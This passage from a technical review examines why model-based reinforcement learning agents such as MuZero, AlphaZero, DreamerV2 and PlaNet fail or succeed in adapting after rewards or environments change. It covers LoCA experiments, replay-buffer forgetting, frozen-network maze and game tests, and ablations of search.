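MuZero adapted better than the model-free baseline at every setting in the table. With ε = 0.1 the advantage is no larger than the measurement uncertainty, but with ε = 0.2 it is clear. Without useful pretraining, MuZero usually learned more slowly than Sarsa, so something it learned in the first two phases must have helped it after the reward changed. Still, its best score is equivalent to more than 2,000 steps of complete failure, while an ideal planner would score 0.

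MuZero seems to have had trouble because the task is long. Reaching an end point from the region where the evaluations start takes roughly 80 to 120 steps, but a search of 50 simulations can look at most 50 steps ahead, even if they all follow a single line. MuZero's search therefore could not reach T1 at the start of an evaluation, so its choice depended on the value network, as in the earlier worked example.

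This also helps explain why the results did not change much when van Seijen and colleagues doubled the budget to 100 simulations. To reach an end point, nearly all of those simulations would have had to follow the same path.

### Why did a noise share of 0.2 work best?

During training, MuZero replaces the prior P(a) at the root with (1 − ε)·P(a) + ε·η(a), where η is a random set of probabilities. Mountain Car has three actions, so the noise adds ε/3 to each on average, or about 0.03 for ε = 0.1, 0.07 for ε = 0.2 and 0.13 for ε = 0.4.

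In the earlier two-action example, a 50-simulation search visited a neglected action only if its prior was at least about 0.05. By that standard, 0.2 is the smallest of the three settings at which the search would usually try a neglected action. The match is suggestive, but I wouldn't rely on it.

The threshold depends on how far apart the values are, and the noise differs from move to move. Doubling the simulations should also have lowered the threshold to about 0.03 and helped the agent with ε = 0.1, but van Seijen and colleagues saw no substantial change. They don't say which noise setting they used for that comparison.

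Too much noise makes the search waste simulations on poor actions, and the resulting visit counts then become training targets for the policy network. With ε at 0.6 or above, MuZero no longer converged to the correct policy. Noise also pushes the search towards behaviour that the agent rarely shows, and He and colleagues found that MuZero's model generalises poorly to policies it has not seen.

The 0.2 setting was also best without useful pretraining, so part of its advantage is unrelated to the reward change. But raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the LoCA regret by about 60%, while it cut the regret without useful pretraining by only 27% (K = 3) or 16% (K = 5). Noise therefore seems to have given some extra help after the change, possibly by widening the agent's experience in Phase 1, keeping the prior less sharp, or leading the agent to T2 sooner in Phase 3. Distinguishing these explanations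 would require changing the noise setting between phases.

### A yes-or-no version of the test

The last possibility reveals a weakness in the regret measure. Once Phase 3 begins, the agent can visit T2 and learn from it, as any reinforcement learner can. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that the speed of this relearning also depends on exploration and on how the agent represents its surroundings, so a regret above zero is weak evidence about whether the agent plans. The regret also depends on the time limit and on where the evaluations start. If the environment is partly random, even a perfect agent may sometimes end up at T1.

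A revised version of the test uses the same task but a different measurement. In every phase, it compares the agent's average return, from starting points all over the environment, with the return of the best possible policy. An agent counts as adaptive if it gets close to the best return in both Phase 1 and Phase 2, after training for long enough in each. If it does so only in Phase 1, it counts as non-adaptive. If it can't solve Phase 1, the test is inconclusive. Phase 3 becomes an optional check on whether the agent can learn the new task at all.

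This version is closer to the devaluation test. After the reward change, the agent experiences only the zone around T1, but it has to choose T2. Learning is off during each evaluation.

Wan and colleagues ran the test on three table-based planners, using the same grid but replacing a quarter of the moves with random ones. The first planner used a one-step model to update the value of a randomly chosen square at each step. The second used the same model but updated only the agent's current square. The third updated random squares but used a two-step model. All three did about equally well in Phase 1, but only the first adapted in Phase 2.

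The second planner works much like the one-step agents in the earlier study, whose regrets of around 1,700 looked close to ideal next to Sarsa's 14,920. This kind of planner fails the new criterion because it relearned quickly in Phase 3, with the help of a good model, and had not worked out the new plan beforehand.

Both failed planners earned less than Sarsa in Phase 2. Sarsa kept going to T1 and collected its reward of 1, while the planners mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. The reason is fairly clear for the planner that updates only its current square. It had corrected the values inside the zone, but those outside still reflected a reward of 4, so staying just outside the zone looked better than going in. The search equations predict this hovering for an agent with a correct reward model and stale values.

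### Two agents that planned with the wrong reward

Wan and colleagues then tested two neural-network agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2. PlaNet has no policy or value network. Before each action, it samples thousands of action sequences, uses its model to predict the reward of each, samples again around the best ones, and repeats. DreamerV2 uses its model to generate imagined experience, trains a policy network and a value network on it, and then acts from the policy network without a search. If agents failed to adapt because they relied on a learned policy, PlaNet would pass and DreamerV2 would fail.

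Neither DreamerV2 nor PlaNet adapted to the reward change in Reacher, a task in which the agent sees an image of a two-jointed arm and has to hold its tip on a target. There were two targets in opposite corners, one of them inside a one-way zone. DreamerV2 trained for a million steps in Phase 1 and half a million in Phase 2, and PlaNet trained for 300,000 and 250,000.

Both agents train their models on a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. For each agent, the experimenters kept the buffer from phase to phase in some runs, and in others emptied it at each change and refilled it with 50 episodes of random behaviour. They then mapped the reward that DreamerV2's model predicted for each position of the arm.

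With the old buffer, the model still overestimated the reward at T1 at the end of Phase 2, because it was training on a mix of old rewards of 4 and new rewards of 1. With the emptied buffer, it predicted the reward at T1 correctly but was completely wrong about the rest of the space. All its new data came from the zone around T1, so the network lost what it had learned about everywhere else, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. PlaNet's maps showed similar errors.

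The old data also hurt performance in Phase 3, when the agents were free to visit T2. Both agents with the old buffer did poorly, and DreamerV2 stayed with the worse target even when the experimenters extended the phase considerably.

The experimenters tried many settings and, where possible, reported the one that worked best in Phase 2 among those that had done well in the other phases. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) warn that tuning over an agent's whole lifetime can give it information that an agent with only one lifetime would not have. Any such information would have helped the agents here, which makes their failure more convincing.

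Wan and colleagues sum up their results as four failure modes:

| Failure mode | Where they found it | What is wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent updates values only for its current state | Grid planner | Value estimates far from the change |
| 2. The model's predictions assume the policy used in training | Grid planner with a two-step model | The model, which contains the old policy |
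| 3. A large replay buffer mixes old rewards with new ones | PlaNet and DreamerV2, buffer kept | The reward model at T1 |
| 4. A neural network forgets what a small buffer leaves out | PlaNet and DreamerV2, buffer emptied | The reward model away from T1 |

None of the four is a policy network that overrides a correct plan.

### A planner that adapted

Wan and colleagues also built an agent that avoids all four. They started from linear Dyna, an older method that learns a model and uses its predictions to update a value function in the background. The original version failed in Phase 2. It planned from artificial inputs with a single feature switched on, whereas a real state in the Mountain Car task has several on at once. Their version plans from states the agent has visited. It uses a simple linear model with sparse features, so learning about one region hardly affects predictions for another.

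The modified agent came close to the best possible return in Phase 2, both when the car always carried out the chosen action and when 30% or 50% of its actions were random. Changing how the agent picked the states to plan from was enough to make it succeed where it had failed before.

A version with neural networks did not adapt. The experimenters varied the size of its replay buffer and tried giving extra weight to experience that ended in a reward, but even the best combination produced a poor policy. When they trained it for longer in Phase 2, its model eventually stopped predicting any reward at T2.

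### Does any of this show habit?

PlaNet is the clearest evidence that not every LoCA failure is a habit. It replans before every action and has no stored policy, yet it failed by continuing to pursue an outcome whose value had dropped. An observer who saw only this behaviour might well call it habitual.

MuZero's poor adaptation is harder to diagnose, but Wan and colleagues attribute part of it to a variant of the first failure mode. The value network's training target ends with a value that MuZero computed by search and stored when it made the move. In Phase 2 the agent gathers new experience only near T1, so the targets for all other states stay as they were in Phase 1. Training on them more can't teach the agent that T1 has lost most of its value.

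This explanation fits the limited reach of MuZero's search, but it comes from reading the algorithm. Wan and colleagues did not test whether MuZero would adapt if its targets were recomputed. Van Seijen and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, also mention in an appendix that they used a target network (a second copy of the network that makes training more stable) "similar to MuZero Reanalyze". If that copy supplied the values at the end of each target, the targets were not fixed in the way the explanation requires. The appendix doesn't give enough detail to tell whether it did.

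The policy network has the same problem, since its stored targets outside the zone still favour T1 in Phase 2, so both networks were probably out of date. The reward model may also have been wrong, since MuZero, like DreamerV2, learns from old experience. The published results include MuZero's regret but not the reward it predicted at T1, so they don't show whether it was.

The experiments also don't show whether longer training before a reward change makes agents adapt less well. Each agent had a fixed amount of training in Phase 1, enough to settle on a good policy. Nobody compared an agent that had just learned the route to T1 with an identical one that had trained on it ten times as long. The experimenters extended some later phases, but that tests only how agents recover after a change.

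### Forgetting only what is out of date

The third and fourth failure modes are hard to avoid together, because a large buffer keeps outdated rewards and a small one discards knowledge that is still correct. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, found a way to avoid both. An ordinary full buffer deletes its oldest entry, wherever that came from. Their buffer checks for stored experience close to the new observation and, if there is already enough of it, deletes the oldest of those nearby entries. New visits to T1 therefore replace old memories of T1 and leave those of T2 in place.

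The agent needs a measure of how close states are to each other. At the start of training it acts at random, and a network learns to give similar codes to states that are one action apart and different codes to other pairs of states. The network then stays fixed, and the agent uses the distance between codes as the distance between states in the environment.

With this buffer, a neural-network version of Dyna adapted on Mountain Car and on a small grid that it saw as an image. On Mountain Car, the buffer held about 30,000 pieces of experience at the end of Phase 2. The best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million, but the agent that used it failed to adapt. On the image grid, agents with the two largest ordinary buffers came close to the best return early in Phase 2, when they had plenty of new data about T1 and still enough old data about everything else. Their performance then fell as the old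 data disappeared, so a test that stopped early would have classed them as adaptive.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 also adapted on Reacher. Because both learn from sequences, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept the recorded sequences but masked the outdated rewards, so the reward model no longer trained on them.

At the end of Phase 2, DreamerV2's model with local forgetting predicted a reward of about 1 for T1, which is correct. With a small ordinary buffer, the prediction was also about 1, but the model had forgotten T2. With a large ordinary buffer, it was about 2.5. The reward at T2 is 2, so an agent that planned perfectly with this model would still go to T1, and more search would not help.

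DreamerV2 adapted even though it chooses actions with a policy network, without searching, and had trained that network thoroughly on the old rewards. Once its reward model was correct, further training on imagined experience changed the policy even in places the agent had not visited since the reward changed. Without continued training, DreamerV2 would keep its old habits, because it has no search to correct the policy network.

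Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the method where exploration was easy and only the reward changed. Reaching a target in Reacher takes about 25 actions on average, and they expect longer tasks to need better planning as well as a better buffer.

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divided the model instead. Their agent groups states by reward and gives each group its own part of the reward model. In LoCA it consistently found three groups, one for T1, one for T2 and one for everything else. When a reward looks anomalous, the agent deletes the old data for that group and retrains only that group's part of the model.

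Versions of Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer with this change adapted faster than the same agents with local forgetting, and the ordinary versions failed again. The results were similar on two harder tests, one with noisy rewards and one in which the ground around T1 also became slippery in Phase 2. In the version of the method that changes less of the model, the agent freezes everything in Phase 2 except its reward prediction for T1, and continues to train its values on the model's predictions. Correcting this small part of the reward model was enough, which is strong evidence that the reward model had been the main obstacle for these agents. However, the method suits LoCA unusually well because the states there fall into a few clear groups by reward.

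### Would Reanalyze help MuZero?

MuZero Reanalyze, the variant that reruns the search on stored positions, seems well suited to fixing stale targets. It resembles the grid planner that passed, which updated randomly chosen squares. States far from T1 would get new policy targets even if the agent had not visited them since the change, and the values at the end of their training targets could come from a recent network.

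But rerunning the search does not change the recorded rewards. Suppose a stored game from Phase 1 ends at T1 with a reward of 4. For any position within ten steps of that ending, a ten-step value target includes the 4, however recent the network is. Targets for earlier positions depend on the values of later ones, so the error can spread back to them. The reward model also trains on these recorded rewards. Reanalyze would therefore work best with a method like local forgetting, which removes the old rewards.

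There appears to be no published LoCA test that compares MuZero with and without Reanalyze, or that combines Reanalyze with local forgetting. The original experiment used a target network, but it can't substitute for this comparison because van Seijen and colleagues did not run a version without one. A useful comparison would hold everything else fixed and track the prior, the value estimates and the predicted reward at T1 through Phase 2.

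### Newer agents face changed bodies more often than changed rewards

LoCA-style tests of agents from 2025 and 2026 are also hard to find. Recent studies of DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, mostly change how the agent's body or surroundings respond to its actions rather than the reward. They show that old data is still a problem, but not what happens when an outcome loses its value.

In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) permanently halved the strength of a simulated walking robot's joints partway through training. DreamerV3 then averaged a return of 177 with its full replay buffer and 323 with only the latest 10,000 steps of experience. When the joints alternated between full and half strength, the full buffer did better, with a return of 481 against 290. When the strength never changed,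 discarding old data lowered the return from 936 to 735. Giving less weight to experience that the model predicted badly did not help after the permanent change. A third buffer, which keeps a more varied sample of past experience, reached 387 after the permanent change and 484 when the strength alternated, but it also did worse than the full buffer when nothing changed.

So DreamerV3 has much the same dilemma as its predecessor. Whether forgetting helps depends on whether the change will last, which an agent can't predict when it first receives a lower reward. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026), a DreamerV3 agent monitors its model's errors and discards old experience when they suggest a change. This avoids the drawbacks of constant forgetting, but the agent discards experience by age, so in LoCA it would risk losing its experience of T2 along with the old reward at T1.

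In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026), the agent keeps its reward predictor frozen after the initial training and updates only its predictions of how the world moves. That is reasonable for a damaged robot whose goal hasn't changed. If the goal lost its value, the agent could not learn this from experience and would keep finding new routes to it. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that a DreamerV3 agent needed about 40,000 steps to move from a simulated car to a real one, and about 10,000 to adjust to a single change in the real car's handling. It leaves changes to the reward function for future work.

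## Tests of frozen networks in changed environments

The agents in the LoCA experiments had to discover the change themselves, and several ended up with a wrong reward model. Other experimenters avoid this problem by training an agent, freezing its networks, changing the environment, and giving the planner a correct model of the new situation. Any mistakes then come from the old networks or from the way the search uses them. The drawback is that most of these experiments change the layout or physics of the environment but not the reward.

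### Mazes with moved openings

Tamassia and Böhmer trained AlphaZero agents in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom right. Two horizontal walls lie in between, each with one opening. Some agents trained with the upper opening on the left and the lower one on the right, and others with the reverse. Tamassia and Böhmer then moved one or both openings and tested the agents without further training.

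The search used the new maze as its model, but the networks received only the agent's row and column as input. They therefore gave the same output for each square wherever the openings were, just as they would after a change in reward that was not included in their input.

For each maze, they trained ten agents, each with a different random seed, and evaluated each agent with ten more seeds. An agent that reached the goal in t steps scored 0.95ᵗ, and one that took more than 100 steps scored 0.

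Tamassia and Böhmer compared standard AlphaZero with a version that replaces PUCT with UCT, an older rule whose exploration bonus depends only on visit counts. This change should have fixed the problem if the stale prior were the main cause. It helped in some mazes, including two in which only one opening had moved, but the scores stayed far below those of their proposed method, Extra-Deep Planning. When both openings had moved, standard AlphaZero hardly improved even with a fairly large simulation budget.

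This is a fairly weak test of the prior. The search tries every action at a position once before going deeper from there, so even an action the prior rates as unlikely gets a first visit. AlphaZero also did best when C, the constant that multiplies the exploration bonus, was tuned to 0 or 0.1, and at 0 the prior has no effect on the PUCT score. The best standard agents may therefore have made little use of their stale prior, in which case their failure more likely came from the value network or the search itself.

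### Greedy search without loops

Extra-Deep Planning keeps the old value network and makes three changes to the search:

- It sets C to 0, so the search always follows the branch with the highest average value. This produces a narrow, deep tree.
- It keeps part of the tree after each move. Standard implementations start again from nothing, but here the agent continues from the branch that matches its new position. If several branches match, it keeps the deepest.
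- It blocks loops. When a simulated path returns to a square it has already visited, the search removes the action that led back there.

The new method did better than both versions of AlphaZero in every changed maze, although its value network was as out of date as theirs. It solved the mazes with both openings moved even on a small budget.

Tamassia and Böhmer then removed one change at a time in the two hardest mazes. Restoring a large exploration bonus (C = 1) hurt the agent more at small budgets than at large ones. Discarding the tree after each move hurt it more, though this effect also shrank as the budget grew. Without loop blocking, the score fell to nearly zero at every budget they tried.

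A rough calculation shows why loops matter so much. Suppose the agent stands in the right-hand corner of the middle corridor, directly above where the lower opening used to be. The value network still rates this square as four steps from the goal, but the opening is now seven squares to the left. Each step left adds one step of discounting, and the network also rates each new square as one step further from the goal. A simulated path that reaches the new opening therefore scores as badly as one that has bumped into a wall 14 times.

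In the corner, the agent can bump into the wall below or beside it. That gives more than 16,000 sequences of fewer than 14 bumps, all of which look better than walking to the new opening. The search works with averages, so it wouldn't try them strictly in order, but a modest search budget clearly isn't enough to get through them all. With loop blocking, the search discards each bump immediately after trying it.

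The distances in this example are illustrative, but Tamassia and Böhmer saw the same pattern in a tree of 512 nodes, which was very large for their mazes. Without loop blocking, the search stayed near the right-hand corner and never went past the obstacle. When loops were blocked, it reached the goal many times and concentrated on routes that led there.

A stale value network therefore doesn't have to ruin an agent's choices, provided the search reaches far enough to find real rewards. But the test was easy, because the mazes are small, the result of every move is certain, and the agent can recognise a repeated square exactly. In a continuous environment, someone would have to decide how close two states must be to count as the same.

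### Weighing old values against a fresh search

In Extra-Deep Planning, old estimates still guide the search. Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, keep the two apart. They first run a plain Monte Carlo tree search in an up-to-date simulator, with random play instead of a value network to estimate how each path ends. Only then do they bring in the old network, by choosing the action with the highest

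α · Q₀(s,a) + (1 − α) · G(s,a)

Here Q₀ is the old network's estimate of the return after taking action a in state s, and G is the fresh search's estimate. The weight α ranges from 0, where the agent relies entirely on the search, to 1, where it relies entirely on the old network.

In the maze with the cheese and the cracker, the old values at the junction are 1 for left and 0.5 for right. After the cheese becomes worthless, an accurate search returns 0 for left and 0.5 for right. The combined score is α for left and 0.5 for right, so the agent goes to the cracker whenever α is below 0.5. The old network can't prevent the search from trying the right turn, because it isn't used until the search has finished.

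Pettet and colleagues prove that the agent picks the best action if

αε + (1 − α)δ ≤ ψ/2

where ε is the largest error in the old values, δ is the largest error in the search's estimates, and ψ is the gap between the best action and the second best. At the junction, ε is 1, δ is 0 and ψ is 0.5, so the guarantee holds for α up to 0.25. This is stricter than the actual limit of 0.5 because the proof allows for the worst combination of errors.

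The proof works for a changed reward as well as a changed environment, because it doesn't depend on why the old values are wrong. However, the formula for ε assumes that the rewards have stayed the same. It is also too loose to be of much practical use. For the most slippery version of one test game, in which the return can't exceed 1, it allows an error of about 13,000.

The agent chooses α by trying several settings in the updated simulator with a small number of simulations and keeping the one that earns the most reward. On one task, 25 simulations gave nearly the same α as 100. If the simulator contained a new reward, this procedure should select a lower α because the old value estimates would be misleading.

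Pettet and colleagues tested the method on four standard tasks. In Cart Pole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In Frozen Lake it crosses a slippery grid with holes, in Cliff Walking it walks along an edge, and in Lunar Lander it lands a spacecraft. They changed gravity, the mass of the pole, the slipperiness or the wind, but never the reward. The table shows some of their average scores.

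| Task and condition | Old network alone | Fresh search alone | AlphaZero | Policy-augmented search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, original gravity (9.8) | 2,500 | 846 | 2,403 | 2,500 |
| Cart Pole, gravity 50 | 22 | 779 | 1,920 | 2,500 |
| Cart Pole, pole of 1.2 kg | 1,250 | 803 | 2,093 | 1,716 |
| Frozen Lake, one move in three goes as intended | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Cliff Walking, 10% chance of slipping | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
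| Lunar Lander, no wind | 256 | −77 | −286 | 256 |
| Lunar Lander, wind 20 | 113 | −119 | −253 | 113 |

Policy-augmented search usually came first or tied for first, although AlphaZero beat it with pole masses of 1.2 and 1.3 kg. Mixing old and new estimates clearly beat both the old network and plain search only in Cart Pole and Frozen Lake. In Cliff Walking, the selection procedure set α to 0 once the agent could slip, which reduces the method to plain search. In Lunar Lander, the scores match those of the old network.

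AlphaZero's results in Lunar Lander reveal nothing about adaptation, because it scored −286 even without wind and had evidently never learned the task.

Frozen Lake and Cliff Walking are more informative. In every slippery version of the two games, AlphaZero scored within 0.03 of the old network, even though its search had the new physics. On the most slippery lake, a search without networks did almost eight times as well as AlphaZero. AlphaZero's networks seem to have prevented its search from benefiting from a correct model.

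Pettet and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero did badly on Frozen Lake because it relied on a value network from the original environment, whereas their own method simulates to the end. For Cliff Walking, they point to the prior's preference for actions that used to be good. They didn't test a version with only one of the two networks removed, so the scores don't show whether the prior or the value network was responsible.

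The exploration constant may also explain why AlphaZero adapted better in Cart Pole than in Frozen Lake. Pettet and colleagues report a value of 50, far above MuZero's 1.25. If they used it on Frozen Lake, the prior would have far outweighed the values. If an old action had a prior of 0.99 and an alternative had a value higher by 1, the largest possible difference, the PUCT formula would give the alternative only about 8 of 500 simulations. In Cart Pole the discounted return can reach 100, so the values have much more influence with the same constant. Pettet and colleagues would need to repeat the test with a smaller constant to check this explanation.

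Policy-augmented search is meant as a stopgap while an agent retrains. Updating AlphaZero's networks for Cart Pole took 31,800 seconds (almost nine hours), while policy-augmented search with 100 simulations took 49 seconds. It also performed fairly well when random errors were added to the simulator's gravity, and it beat AlphaZero in most of those tests.

### A brick in a new place

*Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (Tan and Motani, 2022) tested AlphaZero on a change that its network could observe, whereas the networks in the mazes couldn't observe that the walls had moved. Two players take turns on a 7-by-7 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. A brick blocks one square from the start, and the network receives the brick's position as part of its input. With perfect play, the first player can win wherever the brick is.

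Tan and Motani trained AlphaZero for two weeks with a brick in the centre of the board, then tested it against Minimax, a program that looks two moves ahead and scores positions with handwritten rules. With the brick still in the centre, AlphaZero moved first and won all 100 games, even without search, so its policy network had fully learned a winning strategy. When Tan and Motani moved the brick one square diagonally, AlphaZero lost all 100 games, and increasing the number of simulations from 100 to 1,000 made no difference.

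Plain tree search with 10,000 simulations and no network won 51 of 100 games against the same opponent. All of Tan and Motani's results for plain search, including this score, are identical for the two brick positions. Results from separate games on each board would be unlikely to match exactly, so I would treat this comparison with caution.

They also tested AlphaZero with the brick on each of the 49 squares, playing ten games per square. Some versions had trained with the brick in two or three different places.

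| Brick positions in training | Games won with 100 simulations | Games won with 1,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28.4% | 74.3% |
| Two | 62.4% | 84.7% |
| Three | 90.4% | 98.6% |

Extra search helped a great deal when the tests covered every square on the board, so the total failure in the first test was partly due to an unlucky choice of square. Varied training helped even more. An agent trained on three brick positions did better with 100 simulations than an agent trained on only one position did with 1,000.

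This failure may not be much like a habit. Tan and Motani show that one winning sequence for the original board also works after the brick moves, so an agent that repeated those moves would have won. AlphaZero may instead have lost because its networks gave unreliable outputs for an input they had never received. Training used only one brick position, so that part of the input never changed and the networks could not learn what it meant. A reward change that doesn't appear in the networks' input wouldn't cause this problem, because the input would be familiar.

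### Atari games made easier

Agents without search provide a useful comparison. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) introduced HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games. Many of the changes make a game easier. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one altered version stops all the cars.

The study tested DQN, C51, i-DQN, PPO and IMPALA, along with several agents that receive a list of objects instead of raw pixels. All are model-free, and it didn't test AlphaZero, MuZero or any other planning agent.

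Performance fell on most of the altered games. IMPALA, one of the stronger agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games that Blüml and colleagues also gave to people. Agents that received objects as input handled new colours well, but most changes to gameplay still lowered their performance.

In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can learn to read the ball's position from the opponent's paddle. The agent's behaviour looks right in training, but this shortcut fails if the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent, even though the game is no harder.

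About 130 people played the same 15 games, and their scores rose on 13 of them. The comparison somewhat favors the people, because they had 15 minutes with each altered game and could learn as they played, while the agents' networks were frozen. A devaluation test has to rule out such relearning.

Some of the alterations also change how many points the player can earn. One version of Bank Heist gives more points for each robbery but also adds police cars that chase the player, so its results can't isolate the effect of the reward. In Kangaroo, the player can earn points by punching monkeys on the way to rescuing a young kangaroo, and one version removes the monkeys. This eliminates a source of reward, whereas devaluation would leave the monkeys in place and make punching them worth no points.

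### From moved walls to changed rewards

The results for the prior should carry over to a change in reward, as long as the change doesn't appear in the policy network's input. If the exploration constant is large enough for the prior to outweigh the search after a wall moves, the prior will also outweigh it after the cheese loses its value.

The value network's errors occur in different places when the openings move than when the goal is devalued. In the mazes, the goal was still worth 1 after the openings moved. The network's estimates still reflected the old routes, but they were roughly right once a simulated path had passed the last wall. After a devaluation, which the maze experiments did not test, the estimates are worst close to the old goal, where a greedy search goes first.

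Extra-Deep Planning might still do well. A greedy search would quickly reach the worthless cheese and find no reward there, and loop blocking would stop it from pacing back and forth outside, as the agents with stale values did in the earlier examples. But loop blocking only prevents a single path from repeating a square, so different paths can still cross the same one. The search would soon run out of ways to approach the cheese in a narrow corridor, but an open room has many more, and each path that stops short of the cheese ends on a square to which the network still gives a high value.

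Reusing the tree also creates a new risk. If the reward changes mid-episode, the saved tree still contains averages from before the change, so the agent would have outdated values in its search as well as in its network. Tamassia and Böhmer make a similar point about environments that keep changing during a test.

These experiments are less useful for understanding MuZero, which would have to learn about the changed environment before it could plan in it. If a wall moved, MuZero could keep planning routes through the wall's new position until its model was updated.

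It is hard to find an experiment that changes only the reward while keeping an AlphaZero or MuZero network frozen. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a toolkit for testing agents in changing environments, classifies 11 earlier studies by what changes. Four change only how the environment responds to actions, four change both that and the reward, and three change only the reward. Those three all study bandits, problems in which the agent chooses repeatedly from the same options and has no sequence of actions to plan.

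The closest existing test of a reward change may be transfer between games with different victory conditions. In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) moved AlphaZero-like networks from one board game to another, sometimes without further training, and some of the games differed in how they were won. If the board, pieces and legal moves stayed the same, such a transfer would change only the reward. The network's inputs would not show the change, because the method matches inputs by what they represent on the board and ignores differences in the rules. However, Soemers and colleagues studied how much earlier training helps in a new game, rather than whether an agent that uses search can stop pursuing the old goal.

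Small changes to Tamassia and Böhmer's mazes would allow a direct test. An experimenter could add a second, smaller reward, train the agent as before, and then make the larger reward worthless in the simulator without moving any walls. Nothing in the networks' inputs would reveal the change. The comparisons described earlier would then distinguish the effects of a stale prior from those of a stale value network. The original agents needed only 600 to 900 training episodes, so training some of them for ten times as long to test whether they adapt less well would also take little compute.

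## Experiments that remove the search, and measurements of the learned model

To replan after a reward change, an agent needs a search that still affects its choices and a model that can evaluate actions it has stopped taking. Researchers have measured both, but only while the reward stayed the same. They found that many trained agents hardly need their search. An agent that has learned to imitate its search should do well without it as long as the reward stays the same, so this finding doesn't show that such agents would carry on out of habit after a devaluation. The measurements of the model are more worrying, because MuZero's predictions are worst for behaviour that the agent rarely shows, and a new reward may require such behaviour.

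### What MuZero loses without its search

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the components of MuZero on eight tasks. Five were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a toy version of Ms. Pacman called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a 9-by-9 board. The other three were balancing a double pendulum (Acrobot), making a simulated cheetah run, and making a simulated humanoid stand. The full agents solved 97% of the Sokoban puzzles and won 72% of their Go games against a program that plays like a good amateur.

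MuZero uses search to set the policy network's training targets, to choose moves during training, which affects the experience it collects, and to choose moves during testing. Hamrick and colleagues trained versions of MuZero that used a deep search for only some of these purposes. Where a version didn't use deep search, it computed targets by looking one step ahead or sampled moves from the policy network. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is that of full MuZero.

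| Search for training targets | Search for moves in training | Search for moves in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

An agent that had searched throughout training kept about nine tenths of its score when tested with its policy network alone. Search at test time gave only a small boost on most tasks, although it was crucial in Acrobot and Go. In a separate comparison that excluded Go, search at test time added a median of 7.4 percentage points.

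Larger search budgets did not help much either. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points below the score at the usual budget, possibly because the model's errors add up over longer simulations. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with a perfect simulator, extra search raised the median score by only about 2 points. Ms. Pacman scores more than doubled, but the simulator also let the search use information that players can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

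Searching only two steps ahead was enough to train a reasonably good policy network, even in Sokoban and Go. A search this shallow depends almost entirely on the value network, which works as long as the reward stays the same. If the reward changed, the search would mostly return the old values, as in the worked example with T1 and T2.

Hamrick and colleagues also trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them in new ones. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, beyond which scores dropped sharply. Search with the simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, and scores began to fall only at 3,125 simulations. The agents still did much worse than they would have after training directly on the new mazes. This fits the results for frozen networks, where a correct model was often not enough. But the scoring rules were the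 same in every maze, so the agents never had to give up a goal.

### AlphaZero agents that need their search

AlphaZero can depend on its search much more heavily, even in a game as simple as Tic-Tac-Toe. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained it on 500,000 games, with 25 simulations per move. Tic-Tac-Toe is small enough to check the network against the correct answer in every legal position. With search, the agent soon played perfectly. Grupen's doctoral dissertation, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), which also covers this work, adds a test without search, in which the agent played considerably worse against a perfect opponent.

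Some of this drop may have occurred because the agent, without search, sampled its moves from the policy network's probabilities. If the network gives a losing move a probability of 5%, the agent will sometimes play it, and a perfect opponent will exploit every such mistake. In many of MuZero's tasks, a single mistake matters less, which may be why its performance fell less without search. Go was one of the exceptions, since one bad move can also decide the game there.

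In some positions, AlphaZero's policy network chose a winning move while its value network confidently predicted a loss. AlphaZero's loss function trains the two outputs separately and doesn't require them to agree. Grupen and colleagues found that the search hid these disagreements, because the agent could play perfectly despite them. The value errors were largest in positions that the agent had rarely or never visited in training.

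When rewards change, the agent may have to evaluate positions it used to avoid. Its value estimates for those positions may have been wrong even under the old reward.

To reduce the errors, Grupen and colleagues developed VISA-VIS, which changes AlphaZero's training in two ways. The agent sometimes chooses its move by looking one step ahead with the value network instead of running a full search. It also trains on rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of positions, picking the copy whose value estimate differs most from the original's. In Tic-Tac-Toe, these changes cut the average squared value error in unfamiliar positions from 1.44 to 0.64, out of a maximum of 4. The policy network also played better without search, though still not perfectly.

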